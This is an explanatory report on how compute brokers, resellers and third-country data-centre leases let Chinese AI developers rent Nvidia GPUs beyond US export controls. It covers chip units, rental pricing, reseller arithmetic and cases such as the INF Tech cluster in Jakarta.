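# Compute brokers and the resale of cloud GPU capacity to Chinese AI developers

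## Renting AI chips instead of buying them: terms, actors and units

A compute broker arranges or resells the use of AI chips, usually chips it does not own. Brokers and small cloud companies are now one way for Chinese AI developers to use processors that US export controls keep them from buying. Those controls date from October 2022 and apply to chips as goods that cross a border or change hands. When a developer in Beijing rents time on a machine in Malaysia, it sends its program and data there over a network and gets the results back, while the machine stays in Malaysia and keeps the same owner.

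Much of the AI industry rents its chips. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, the leading US developers OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on capacity rented from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Leasing chips abroad is therefore an ordinary business arrangement for a Chinese developer. Policymakers care about it because of who the customer is, and sometimes because of how the customer got the lease.

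### Clusters, training and inference

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. The GPUs relevant to this report come mostly from the US company Nvidia. They include the H100 (2022) and H200 (2024), from its "Hopper" generation, and newer "Blackwell" chips such as the B200. Training a leading model takes many GPUs, so operators mount them in servers, commonly eight to a server for Hopper and 72 to a rack for the larger Blackwell systems, and connect the servers into a cluster with a fast network.

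Training needs a fast network because the chips must constantly exchange results. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps, often hundreds of thousands of them. In each step, groups of chips process different portions of the training data, calculate how the weights should change, and pool their corrections before the next step begins. A large model also does not fit into one chip's memory, so the chips in a group hold different pieces of it and pass intermediate results back and forth within every step. One slow connection can leave thousands of expensive processors idle. Ten thousand GPUs in one hall are therefore far more useful for training than ten thousand scattered over twenty cities. Some developers train across several sites, but they need fast dedicated lines between the sites or methods that exchange corrections less often.

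Inference, running the finished model for users, is less demanding than training. Users' questions do not depend on one another, and a copy of the model fits on a server or a rack, so an operator can put copies wherever it finds spare capacity. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that training is usually limited by the chips' processing speed and inference by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

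A company that wants to train a model looks for one large block of linked GPUs for weeks or months, while a company that wants to serve users can rent small lots from several suppliers. Reinforcement learning, now a standard later stage of training, has blurred this distinction somewhat. It requires the model to produce huge numbers of trial answers for grading, and producing them is inference, which can run on loosely connected machines.

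### What the export controls forbid

"Forbid" is shorthand for a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, in Country Group D:5. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a seller also needs one if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. This rule has applied since November 2023. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company therefore cannot order H100s for a data centre in Malaysia unless the seller has a licence.

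BIS now reviews applications to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to China case by case, but it still presumes denial for re-exports of the same chips from other countries, the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review.

A tenant, by contrast, receives no chip. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes US congressman Michael Lawler telling the House in 2025 that "physical export controls" do not reach remote access, so China could "access our tech through the cloud". Most of the industry read the law the same way. BIS has since made claims about the legality of some older arrangements, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by lawyers at Morrison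 Foerster, calls those claims contestable.

### From chip maker to end user

A rental can involve up to seven kinds of company. The chip maker, usually Nvidia, designs the GPU and has a foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture it. A server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, builds the GPUs into servers with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. In many sales, the buyer deals with the server maker rather than with Nvidia.

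The buyer owns the chips. It pays for the servers, often with borrowed money, and bears the loss if they stand idle. The data-centre landlord supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and may never touch the machines. The cloud operator installs the software, gives customers their log-ins and bills them for the hours they use. Among intermediaries, a broker in the narrow sense introduces a customer to an operator for a fee, while a reseller signs for capacity in its own name and sells it on under a second contract. The end user is the company whose work runs on the chips.

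Few deals involve seven separate firms, because one company often fills several roles. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own chips, run many of the buildings that house them and operate the cloud service. Google also designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and is a major end user through its laboratory Google DeepMind. A neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs, typically owns the chips and operates the service but leases space from a landlord. CoreWeave is the best-known example. Companies also take different roles in different deals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists SpaceX, whose xAI unit trains its own models, among the firms that began renting capacity to Anthropic in 2026.

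Each company in the chain normally knows little beyond its own customer. The server maker knows the owner's name, and the landlord knows its tenant's. If the operator sells through a reseller, the operator's contract names the reseller rather than the end user. Each added link makes it easier for an end user to stay hidden and for a supplier to say truthfully that it did not know who the end user was.

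### Units

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number in a calculation. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and on most AI chips halving the bit length doubles the speed. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a seller cannot lower the score by quoting a different format. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* puts the B200's 16-bit speed at 2,250 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, a little under 2.3 times that of the H100.

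BIS adopted the measure in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after companies complained that its previous one did not define "operations". BIS counts a multiplication and its accompanying addition as two operations, as manufacturers' data sheets do. Data sheets often also list a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because it assumes that half the numbers are zeros, but TPP uses the lower, "dense" speed. Under the 2023 rule, the strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for a chip with high enough performance per unit of silicon area. The H100's TPP is almost ten times the lower limit.

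TPP rates one chip for legal purposes. To compare whole fleets, analysts use the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Epoch AI rates the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems at 2.53 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, which performs 1,299 trillion operations per second, comes to about 0.66. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus site held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips, by IFP's count. The GB200s made up 13% of the chips but contributed about 76,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the total, while the older models contributed 200,000.

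H100e measures only 8-bit processing speed, so it misses other differences between chips. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same processing speed as an H100, but its larger and faster memory makes it better for inference. The unit also ignores 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips can do and Hopper chips cannot. This omission matters more for inference than for training, where it has mattered little so far. IFP found no sign at the end of 2025 that any leading company was training large models in 4-bit at scale.

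Data centre announcements often give capacity in megawatts without specifying the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts and a GB200 about 2.1, including each chip's share of the server and other equipment. One megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s, which provide roughly 1,200 H100e. A megawatt figure is hard to interpret without knowing the chip generation, and harder still if it covers the whole site, because cooling and losses can raise a site's draw to between 1.1 and 1.7 times that of its computers.

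To get from a cluster to the size of a training run takes one more formula:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and trains with 8-bit numbers, running the chips at 30% of their peak speed. The run would take 1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little under half of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer would use 2.16 million GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour, the usual unit of sale) and pay between $4 million and $5 million at the 2024 price of a little over $2 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract.

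The third factor is the hardest for outsiders to know. Chips lose time waiting for one another, for data and for repairs, and a poor network can greatly reduce the share of peak performance they reach. News reports of a lease usually give the number of chips and sometimes the length of the contract, but seldom how well the cluster ran or how much of the time went to training. An estimate of a model's training compute based on the size of a lease is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

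### Open renting, concealed renting and smuggling

Accounts of Chinese access to US chips often run together three practices that differ in law and leave different evidence.

In open renting, the Chinese company, or a subsidiary that does not hide its parent, signs for the capacity, and the supplier knows who the customer is. ABC News reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. In November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced chips to any data centre that the sender knows will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. The requirement does not cover smaller rentals or capacity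 for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users.

Concealed renting looks the same in the data centre, but the name on the contract is false or incomplete. For example, a developer in Hangzhou might have an acquaintance's firm in Singapore sign the lease, pay the invoices and pass on the log-ins. The chips remain at the location listed in their export papers, so an inspector who counted them would find none missing. A tenant might conceal its identity because the cloud company's own policy excludes Chinese customers or, since November 2026, because using its real name would trigger the licence requirement.

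Smuggling involves the physical chips. Someone obtains them for an approved buyer or place, then sends them on to another without a licence. Export lawyers call this diversion. Megaspeed is an example here too, though so far only a suspected one. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through its territory to Malaysia. An unlicensed sale to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia also breaks the rules, even if the chips never enter China.

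One company can appear under two of these headings, which is a reason to keep the evidence for each separate. Proof that a Chinese developer rents GPUs in Malaysia does not show that anyone smuggled them. If anything, it is evidence against smuggling, because GPUs that the developer is using in a Malaysian data centre have not gone to China.

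## How GPU capacity is bought in bulk and resold

Most resale of GPU time happens because chip owners and many of their users want different terms, and it is unrelated to China or export controls. An owner has usually borrowed to buy machines that lose value as newer ones arrive, so it looks for a customer who will pay for all of them, around the clock, for years. A start-up may want 64 chips for six weeks. Intermediaries make money by buying capacity in bulk and reselling it in smaller amounts for shorter periods. The consulting firm BCG projects the market for AI computing power will grow from $360 billion in 2025 to roughly $2.3 trillion in 2030.

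### Contract types

A customer who reserves capacity commits to a number of GPUs for a fixed period at a fixed hourly price, and owes that price for every hour, even when the GPUs sit idle. Gas and electricity traders call such terms take-or-pay. For contracts of a year or more, the customer typically pays about 25% in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

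Reservations differ mainly in length. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports that mid-market contracts run from three months to about three years. Customers for these include AI start-ups and smaller AI laboratories. Contracts of four or five years belong mostly to the big laboratories, which take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These laboratories often help design the cluster and usually rent "bare metal", meaning that the operator hands over the machines without its own cloud software. A neocloud can also use a five-year contract to borrow, because it can show the lender contracted income for the full length of the loan.

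On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time. The operator seldom changes its posted price, so when demand rises, more machines are occupied first and the price goes up only later. Spot capacity is normally cheaper because the operator can take the machine back at short notice, but it can cost more during a shortage. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 on spot terms, nearly four times the $3.68 listed for that chip in SemiAnalysis's own index in April.

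A company that has reserved more GPU capacity than it needs can sublet the rest, unless its contract forbids this. It still owes the operator for the full reservation and collects rent from the subtenant under a second contract. SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces in early 2026, when reservations signed a few months earlier had become worth much more than they cost.

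In white-label resale, the seller puts its own brand on capacity that another company operates. The customer sees the seller's website, log-in page and invoice, and may never learn whose machines it is using. Nvidia, for example, launched DGX Cloud in 2023 and sold it under its own name on servers in the data centres of Oracle and other cloud companies.

### Brokers, marketplaces and resellers

A broker's introductions are worth a fee because operators negotiate large contracts one by one and do not publish the prices. They were worth even more in early 2026, when half of the operators that SemiAnalysis asked were sold out, even for a customer who needed only 64 H100s or H200s. SemiAnalysis does some of this matchmaking alongside its research. Another matchmaker, Compute Exchange, lets buyers compare offers by performance, price, terms and level of support, its management told the video programme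 theCUBE.

Both businesses also measure the market they trade in. SemiAnalysis checks its price index partly against deals it helped arrange, and Compute Exchange has a sister company, Silicon Data, that sells GPU price indices through the Bloomberg terminal. Both know the trade first-hand because they take part in it, but they also earn money when it grows.

Marketplaces offer machines from many owners through one website. On Vast.ai, owners ranging from data-centre companies to individuals list their GPUs at prices they choose. On Akash, customers post what they need and owners bid for the job. This capacity is suitable for experiments and inference, but rarely for training a large model, because the machines are in many different places.

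A reseller signs in its own name, so it owes the operator the full price and has to find customers to cover it. Some of the largest resellers are hyperscalers, the industry's term for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the few other cloud companies of that size. According to SemiAnalysis, a hyperscaler commonly signs the long contract with a neocloud and then resells the capacity to an AI laboratory. The laboratory may be young and losing money, so a bank would hesitate to lend against its promise to pay for five years. The same bank will lend cheaply against the promise of a company with a top credit rating, and the hyperscaler keeps a share of the income for acting as the intermediary. In an article on GPU loans, SemiAnalysis notes that most banks still understand the business poorly and rely on such a guarantor.

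An extra company between the owner of the chips and their user is therefore weak evidence of anything improper.

### What an hour costs

The H100 has no single rental price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of neocloud transactions with a sample of 36 advertised rates from the same week in October and found that the typical advertised rate was 29% higher. Published rate cards vary by much more than that. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), last updated in October 2026, covers more than 15 cloud companies. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) surveys the market on behalf of Akash, which has an interest in making its own prices look low.

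| H100, per GPU-hour | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49 | Lowest rate in a comparison of cloud companies, on Vast.ai, October 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
| $2.73 | Akash's own rate, November 2026 | Narahari |
| $2.74 | Neocloud transactions, mid-October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| $3.53 | Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | EconoTimes |
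| $5.97 | Amazon's prepaid "Capacity Blocks", October 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| $6.98 | Microsoft Azure, October 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| $12.29 | Dearest eight-GPU server from a hyperscaler, on demand, 2026 | Narahari |

Part of the price spread reflects differences in the product. A single GPU rented from a stranger comes with little support and no guarantee that it will be available the next day, while a hyperscaler's eight-GPU server comes with fast networking, storage and customer support. Posted prices also exaggerate the spread, because large customers do not pay them. SemiAnalysis adds that operators often change their posted prices after the contract market has moved.

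Prices have also swung widely over time. In SemiAnalysis' history of one-year H100 contracts, the usual range fell from $2.70–$3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 by October 2025. It had risen to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026, although most observers had expected the decline to continue as Blackwell chips arrived. Demand for AI agents and for image and video generation had taken up the spare capacity, and on-demand H100s were sold out from February.

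Rental prices have risen most for the newest chips. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that the spot price of a B200 rose 28% from May to November 2026, while prices rose 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which covers the posted prices of 75 providers, the median on-demand rate for a group of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 and the older A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. These medians mix data-centre chips with consumer graphics cards, so they are a better guide to the direction of prices than to the price of any one chip.

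By late November the market may have been turning again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026), in the 30 November newsletter post *AI*, reports that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents. The November average could be well above May's even if rents began to fall during the month.

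### A reseller's arithmetic

Suppose an intermediary reserves 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the middle of SemiAnalysis' range for April 2026, and offers them to smaller customers at $3.50, close to October's median advertised rate.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the reservation covers 8.76 million GPU-hours and costs $21.0 million, of which the intermediary pays about $5.3 million before it has earned anything. Assume another $1 million for staff, software and customers who do not pay. The share of hours it must sell to cover its costs is:

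break-even rate of use = total cost ÷ (GPU-hours reserved × resale price)

The broker breaks even if it sells about 72% of the hours ($22.0 million ÷ (8.76 million × $3.50)). If it sells 85%, it makes about $4.0 million. At 60% it loses $3.6 million, and it still owes the operator every monthly payment.

The resale price matters as much as the rate of use. If the intermediary could get only $2.74 an hour, the price of actual transactions in October, it would have to sell 92% of its hours to break even and would lose about $1.6 million if it sold 85%. A broker who only introduced the parties for, say, 2% of the contract's value would earn about $420,000 and would lose nothing if the chips stood idle.

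Most of the reseller's margin is compensation for this risk. It buys capacity by the year and sells it by the week or the hour, so a fall in the market can leave it paying more than the going rate. A reseller that signed for a year in early 2024 would have paid about $2.80 an hour per chip. By the end of that year, a rival could sign at about $2.00 and undercut it. A reseller that signed at $1.70 in October 2025 benefited from rising prices. By March 2026 the same contract cost $2.35, a difference of about $470,000 a month on 1,000 chips.

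Long contracts do not always have lower rates than short ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were so anxious to secure future capacity that they paid more than the current on-demand rate for long contracts. A broker who buys at such prices and resells the capacity on short terms loses money unless prices keep rising.

The same arithmetic gives a reseller a reason not to question its customers too closely. It has already committed to pay for the chips, so an extra customer costs it almost nothing and brings in the full $3.50 an hour per GPU. A tenant that takes 100 of the 1,000 GPUs for the year is worth about $3.1 million. For a reseller stuck at 65% of capacity, that would turn a loss of roughly $2.1 million into a profit of $1.0 million. The reseller would forgo that revenue if it turned the tenant away over an unclear answer about its parent company.

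### What each resale hides

The example of the 1,000 GPUs also shows how sellers can lose track of who the final customer is. Suppose a neocloud owns and operates the GPUs, and the reseller passes 200 of them to a second firm, which sells them under its own brand. One of that firm's customers takes 50 through a newly founded company in Dubai, acting for a parent company elsewhere.

The neocloud has one customer on file for all 1,000 chips, the reseller, and knows its name, its bank and the dates of the contract. The reseller knows the second firm and perhaps what that firm said about its business. Only the second firm has dealt with the company in Dubai, and it may have seen only a registration certificate and a payment.

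Much of this ignorance comes from ordinary commercial caution. An operator that had a reseller's customer list could approach those customers directly and save them the markup. Resellers therefore have good reason to keep the names to themselves, even when all their customers are uncontroversial, such as US universities.

Resale hides a customer's total GPU rentals as well as its name, because each seller sees only the quantity it sold. A developer that rents 200 GPUs from each of five resellers looks like five modest customers, even if one company owns all the chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, lists this among the difficulties of restricting cloud access, noting that a renter can spread its work over several clusters, contract through shell companies, and hide its IP address with a virtual private network. Splitting work this way is far more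 practical for inference than for training.

The operator of the machines can still measure how much power the servers draw, when they are busy, and how much data goes in and out. Tan notes that cloud companies can monitor what their customers run but generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy. With bare-metal rental, the operator has less of its own software on the machine, so it sees less of what happens inside. Identity checks are therefore the main safeguard, and they work only to the extent that each seller in the chain carries them out and passes on what it learns.

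Resale most easily hides the identity of tenants that rent tens or hundreds of chips, while very large customers are harder to hide. A laboratory that rents 24,000 GPUs for five years and wants a say in the choice of network cables will meet the operator's engineers many times.

### Resold capacity in China, 2023 and 2024

The first detailed public accounts of Chinese organisations renting restricted chips were about this smaller trade. In March 2023, five months after the export controls began, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a state-backed voice-recognition company, was renting access to Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100. Washington had put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019. Exporters need a licence to supply US technology to organisations on the list, and rarely get one. The newspaper based its report on two employees' accounts, according to the extract in Slashdot's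 *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*.

The report also covered SenseTime, a facial-recognition company under the same US restrictions. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites both companies as examples of firms using intermediaries. Their cases differ legally because iFlytek was accused of renting time on chips that someone else owned, while SenseTime was accused of buying components through third parties, which involves a transfer of goods. SenseTime said that it complied with international trade standards.

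One company charged $10 an hour for a server with eight A100s, or $1.25 per chip, about 86% of Amazon's price for a comparable machine, according to TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech*. A severe shortage would normally have pushed the price in China well above the price elsewhere. Some of the sellers were Chinese, and an executive at a cloud company in Shenzhen said that many customers came to it through shell companies. A Chinese cloud company could lawfully own A100s if it had bought them before the controls took effect.

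Reuters reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese state-linked entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services, based on its review of more than 50 tenders that Chinese public bodies had posted over the previous year. Four of the entities named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as the provider, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries rather than directly to Amazon. The sums in the article, which VOA reprinted as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, are small. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips, which it obtained from Yunda Technology. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with its own language model, GeoGPT, planned to spend 184,000 yuan (about $26,000) because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba. The institute later said it had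 not gone ahead, and Reuters could not establish whether it had.

Shenzhen University's money would have bought about 4,800 GPU-hours at $5.78 an hour, SemiAnalysis' average H100 price for early 2024. That is enough to run one eight-GPU server for 25 days, which would let a research group adapt an existing model or run experiments. In 90 days, 1,000 H100s provide 2.16 million GPU-hours, about 450 times as many.

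In a much larger tender, a Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A computing centre in Hefei won the contract. Reuters could not identify the cloud company involved, and the documents did not give the purpose. The servers may have been abroad, or they may already have been in China, fitted with A100s from before October 2022. Two months after the tender, the US government put the university on the Entity List. It cited the university's acquisition of US technology for quantum research with possible military uses, and its role in China's nuclear programme.

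Tan has since repeated the figure of 11 as a count of entities that sought US technology through clouds in third countries, which goes beyond the evidence because the tenders often did not specify a location. ThePrint, which carried the Reuters list of names, describes the Amazon group as entities "accessing or expressing interest in accessing" AI models and computing power. Some buyers wanted models rather than chips. Sichuan University, for example, bought 40 million tokens (the small units of text by which AI companies bill) for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, again from a local supplier. The tenders also leave out private companies, which do not have to publish what they buy. The tenders are good evidence that resale to state institutions was routine, but they give little indication of how much computing power it delivered.

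The universities' tenders gave their names, the product and often the price, so anyone who read them could identify the end user, whether or not Amazon knew. That makes these purchases closer to open renting than to concealed renting, as distinguished earlier. They were also lawful under the usual reading of the rules at the time, and AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable US laws. After Reuters asked questions, Amazon added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts saying that some services were not available in its China regions, and took down several promotional posts.

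Later reporting has mostly been about bigger customers that don't need a retail intermediary. The Information found that Google and Microsoft offered to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China directly to Chinese companies, as did many smaller cloud providers in the United States, Europe and Asia. By late 2025, the deals in the news were for whole clusters in third countries. In one cited by Tan, the internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, more than 40,000 times what Shenzhen University spent.

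The small accounts still matter because the US rule of November 2026 limits the total capacity that a data centre provides to all Chinese-headquartered companies. One eight-H100 server uses about 1% of the 12 million TPP limit. About 95 tenants with one such server each in the same building would exceed it, and if they had all come through resellers, the building's operator might not know that it had any Chinese customers.

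## How a Chinese developer leases a cluster in a third country

A Chinese developer that wants thousands of linked chips for several years, more than a reseller's spare capacity can provide, can get them through a dedicated lease. A company from outside China buys servers to lease to such a developer and places them in a data centre in a third country. It often orders the chips only after it has found the tenant. The developer uses the servers remotely and brings the finished model back to China.

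### The INF Tech cluster

On 12 November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described one such lease. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, had secured the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta, Indonesia. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres then sold 32 racks of 72 GPUs each (2,304 in total) to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million.

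Aivres also found Indosat a customer, INF Tech, and Indosat bought the racks only after INF had signed. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. People from the university reportedly joined the talks, but only INF signed. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025) dates the sale of the racks to mid-2024. Indosat had them in place by October 2025, so INF may have waited more than a year for them.

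PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* wrongly reports that the servers arrived on "Chinese shores", which would make this a smuggling case. The Journal's subheading, which The Wire China (2025) reprinted, places the chips in Indonesia, and Tom's Hardware and Fudzilla both place them in Jakarta.

The subheading also describes the chips as "ready to help" INF, and Fudzilla wrote that training would begin once installation was complete. The November 2025 reports are therefore good evidence of a contract and a delivery, but not of a finished training run. Citing the same Journal article, Tan wrote in May 2026 that INF "has been remotely accessing" the cluster, a stronger claim than the article's subheading makes.

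The cluster is small compared with those of the leading US laboratories, but not trivial. Epoch AI rates each chip at 2.53 H100 equivalents, so the cluster equals about 5,800 H100s. If it ran for 90 days at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, it would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the training compute above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be right for the largest models of 2026, but a company could still train a smaller yet substantial model from scratch on this cluster in a few months.

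### The commitment and the purchase

INF never owned any of the hardware, but its promise to pay for the chips made the purchase worthwhile for Indosat. Indosat could order the chips for Jakarta without a US licence, whereas a seller would have needed one to supply them to INF.

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Aivres is a US company, and Tom's Hardware reports that the restrictions on Inspur do not apply to Aivres as long as it follows US export rules.

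In smaller deals, too, the organisers found customers before buying chips. NDTV reports that Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for more than 300 servers with H100s. His company installed them in Brisbane, Australia, in June 2024, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, invested $5 million. He told Huang and Lin that the fund's managers had urged him to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

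The retellings of the INF deal give neither the rent nor the length of the contract, but the purchase price allows a rough reconstruction. Suppose the owner borrowed the full $100 million at 8% interest and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over five years. It would owe about $25 million a year. The 2,304 chips provide 20.2 million GPU-hours a year, so the loan would cost:

$25.0 million ÷ 20.2 million GPU-hours ≈ $1.24 per GPU-hour

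Electricity would add about 21 cents an hour if each chip draws 2.1 kilowatts and a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents. Cooling, staff, the building and the owner's profit would add more. If the owner could spread the loan over seven years, its cost would fall to about 95 cents an hour.

Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. The contracts are probably this long because they let the owner recover its whole outlay from one tenant and give the tenant a lower price per hour. But Nvidia releases a new generation of GPUs roughly every two years, so in the sixth year the tenant would still be paying for chips at least two generations old.

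### Who loses if the lease fails

The tenant's main risk is paying for chips it has no work for, while the owner's is that the tenant will stop paying. If that happened after two years in the example above, the owner would still owe its lender about $65 million.

A foreign creditor may also struggle to enforce a start-up's promise in Shanghai. A lender therefore has much more reason than a reseller with idle chips to find out who the tenant is and whether it can pay. An investor in a fund, like Ooi, may know only what the manager says about the customers.

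The owner of the chips can try to rent them to a different customer. Huang and Lin found that in early 2025 a Beijing technology firm took over a lease for 200 servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. Replacing Chinese tenants with other kinds of customers is harder if many owners in the region have to do it at the same time.

The US rule of November 2026 raised that prospect. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients recently asked its lenders to extend its loans. The lenders delayed the decision, citing due diligence. In *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, Wong (2026) already uses the term "stranded assets", which means investments that lose their value before they have paid for themselves. The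 contract determines whether the owner or the tenant pays for a change in the law, but the parties seldom publish it.

### Inside the data centre

In the INF deal, Indosat owns the servers and runs the site, which is between a school and a block of luxury flats, according to Fudzilla. In other leases, the server owner rents space from a separate landlord, who bears the risk of the hall sitting empty.

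The INF racks would draw about 4.8 megawatts at Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 kilowatts per chip. An executive of the company behind Indonesia's Sahabat AI platform, apparently Indosat, told Intelligent CIO APAC that the company had 10 megawatts of live capacity for AI chips of all kinds and aimed to reach one gigawatt by 2030. If the 10 megawatts include the INF racks, INF, a Shanghai start-up, accounts for almost half of that capacity.

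Public statements about the project emphasise local use instead. NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals* presents Blackwell GPUs at an Indosat-backed centre as a way for Indonesians to create AI as well as use it. These may or may not be the chips in the INF arrangement. Either way, rent from a foreign tenant can help pay for a site that also serves local customers. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Journal that the INF arrangement would support AI tools for Indonesia and the wider region.

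Once the cluster is running, the tenant's engineers log in from China. They load their data and software, start the training program, and read the measurements it sends back. The operator's staff replace failed parts and keep the network running. Sinha said INF never gets physical access to the chips. INF owns its data, its code and the weights of any model it trains. Indosat owns the machines and does not necessarily know what INF is training on them.

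INF rented openly, and both Indosat and Aivres knew it was the tenant. Nvidia told the Journal that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive any products. That statement covers Aivres and perhaps Indosat, but it leaves open whether Nvidia knew about INF. Lawyers told the newspaper that the deal complied with US rules. Fudzilla adds that this holds only if INF did no work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. INF said it did no research with military uses.

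### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

A developer also has to get its training data to the cluster, and one Chinese company flew it there. Huang and Lin report that in early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The company, which they do not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers copied in the data, planning to build an AI model there, and later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

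They had decided on drives because sending so much data over the internet could take months. The time depends on the speed of the connection:

transfer time = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

| Connection speed | 80 terabytes of training data | 300 gigabytes of results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 74 days | 6.7 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 7.4 days | 40 minutes |
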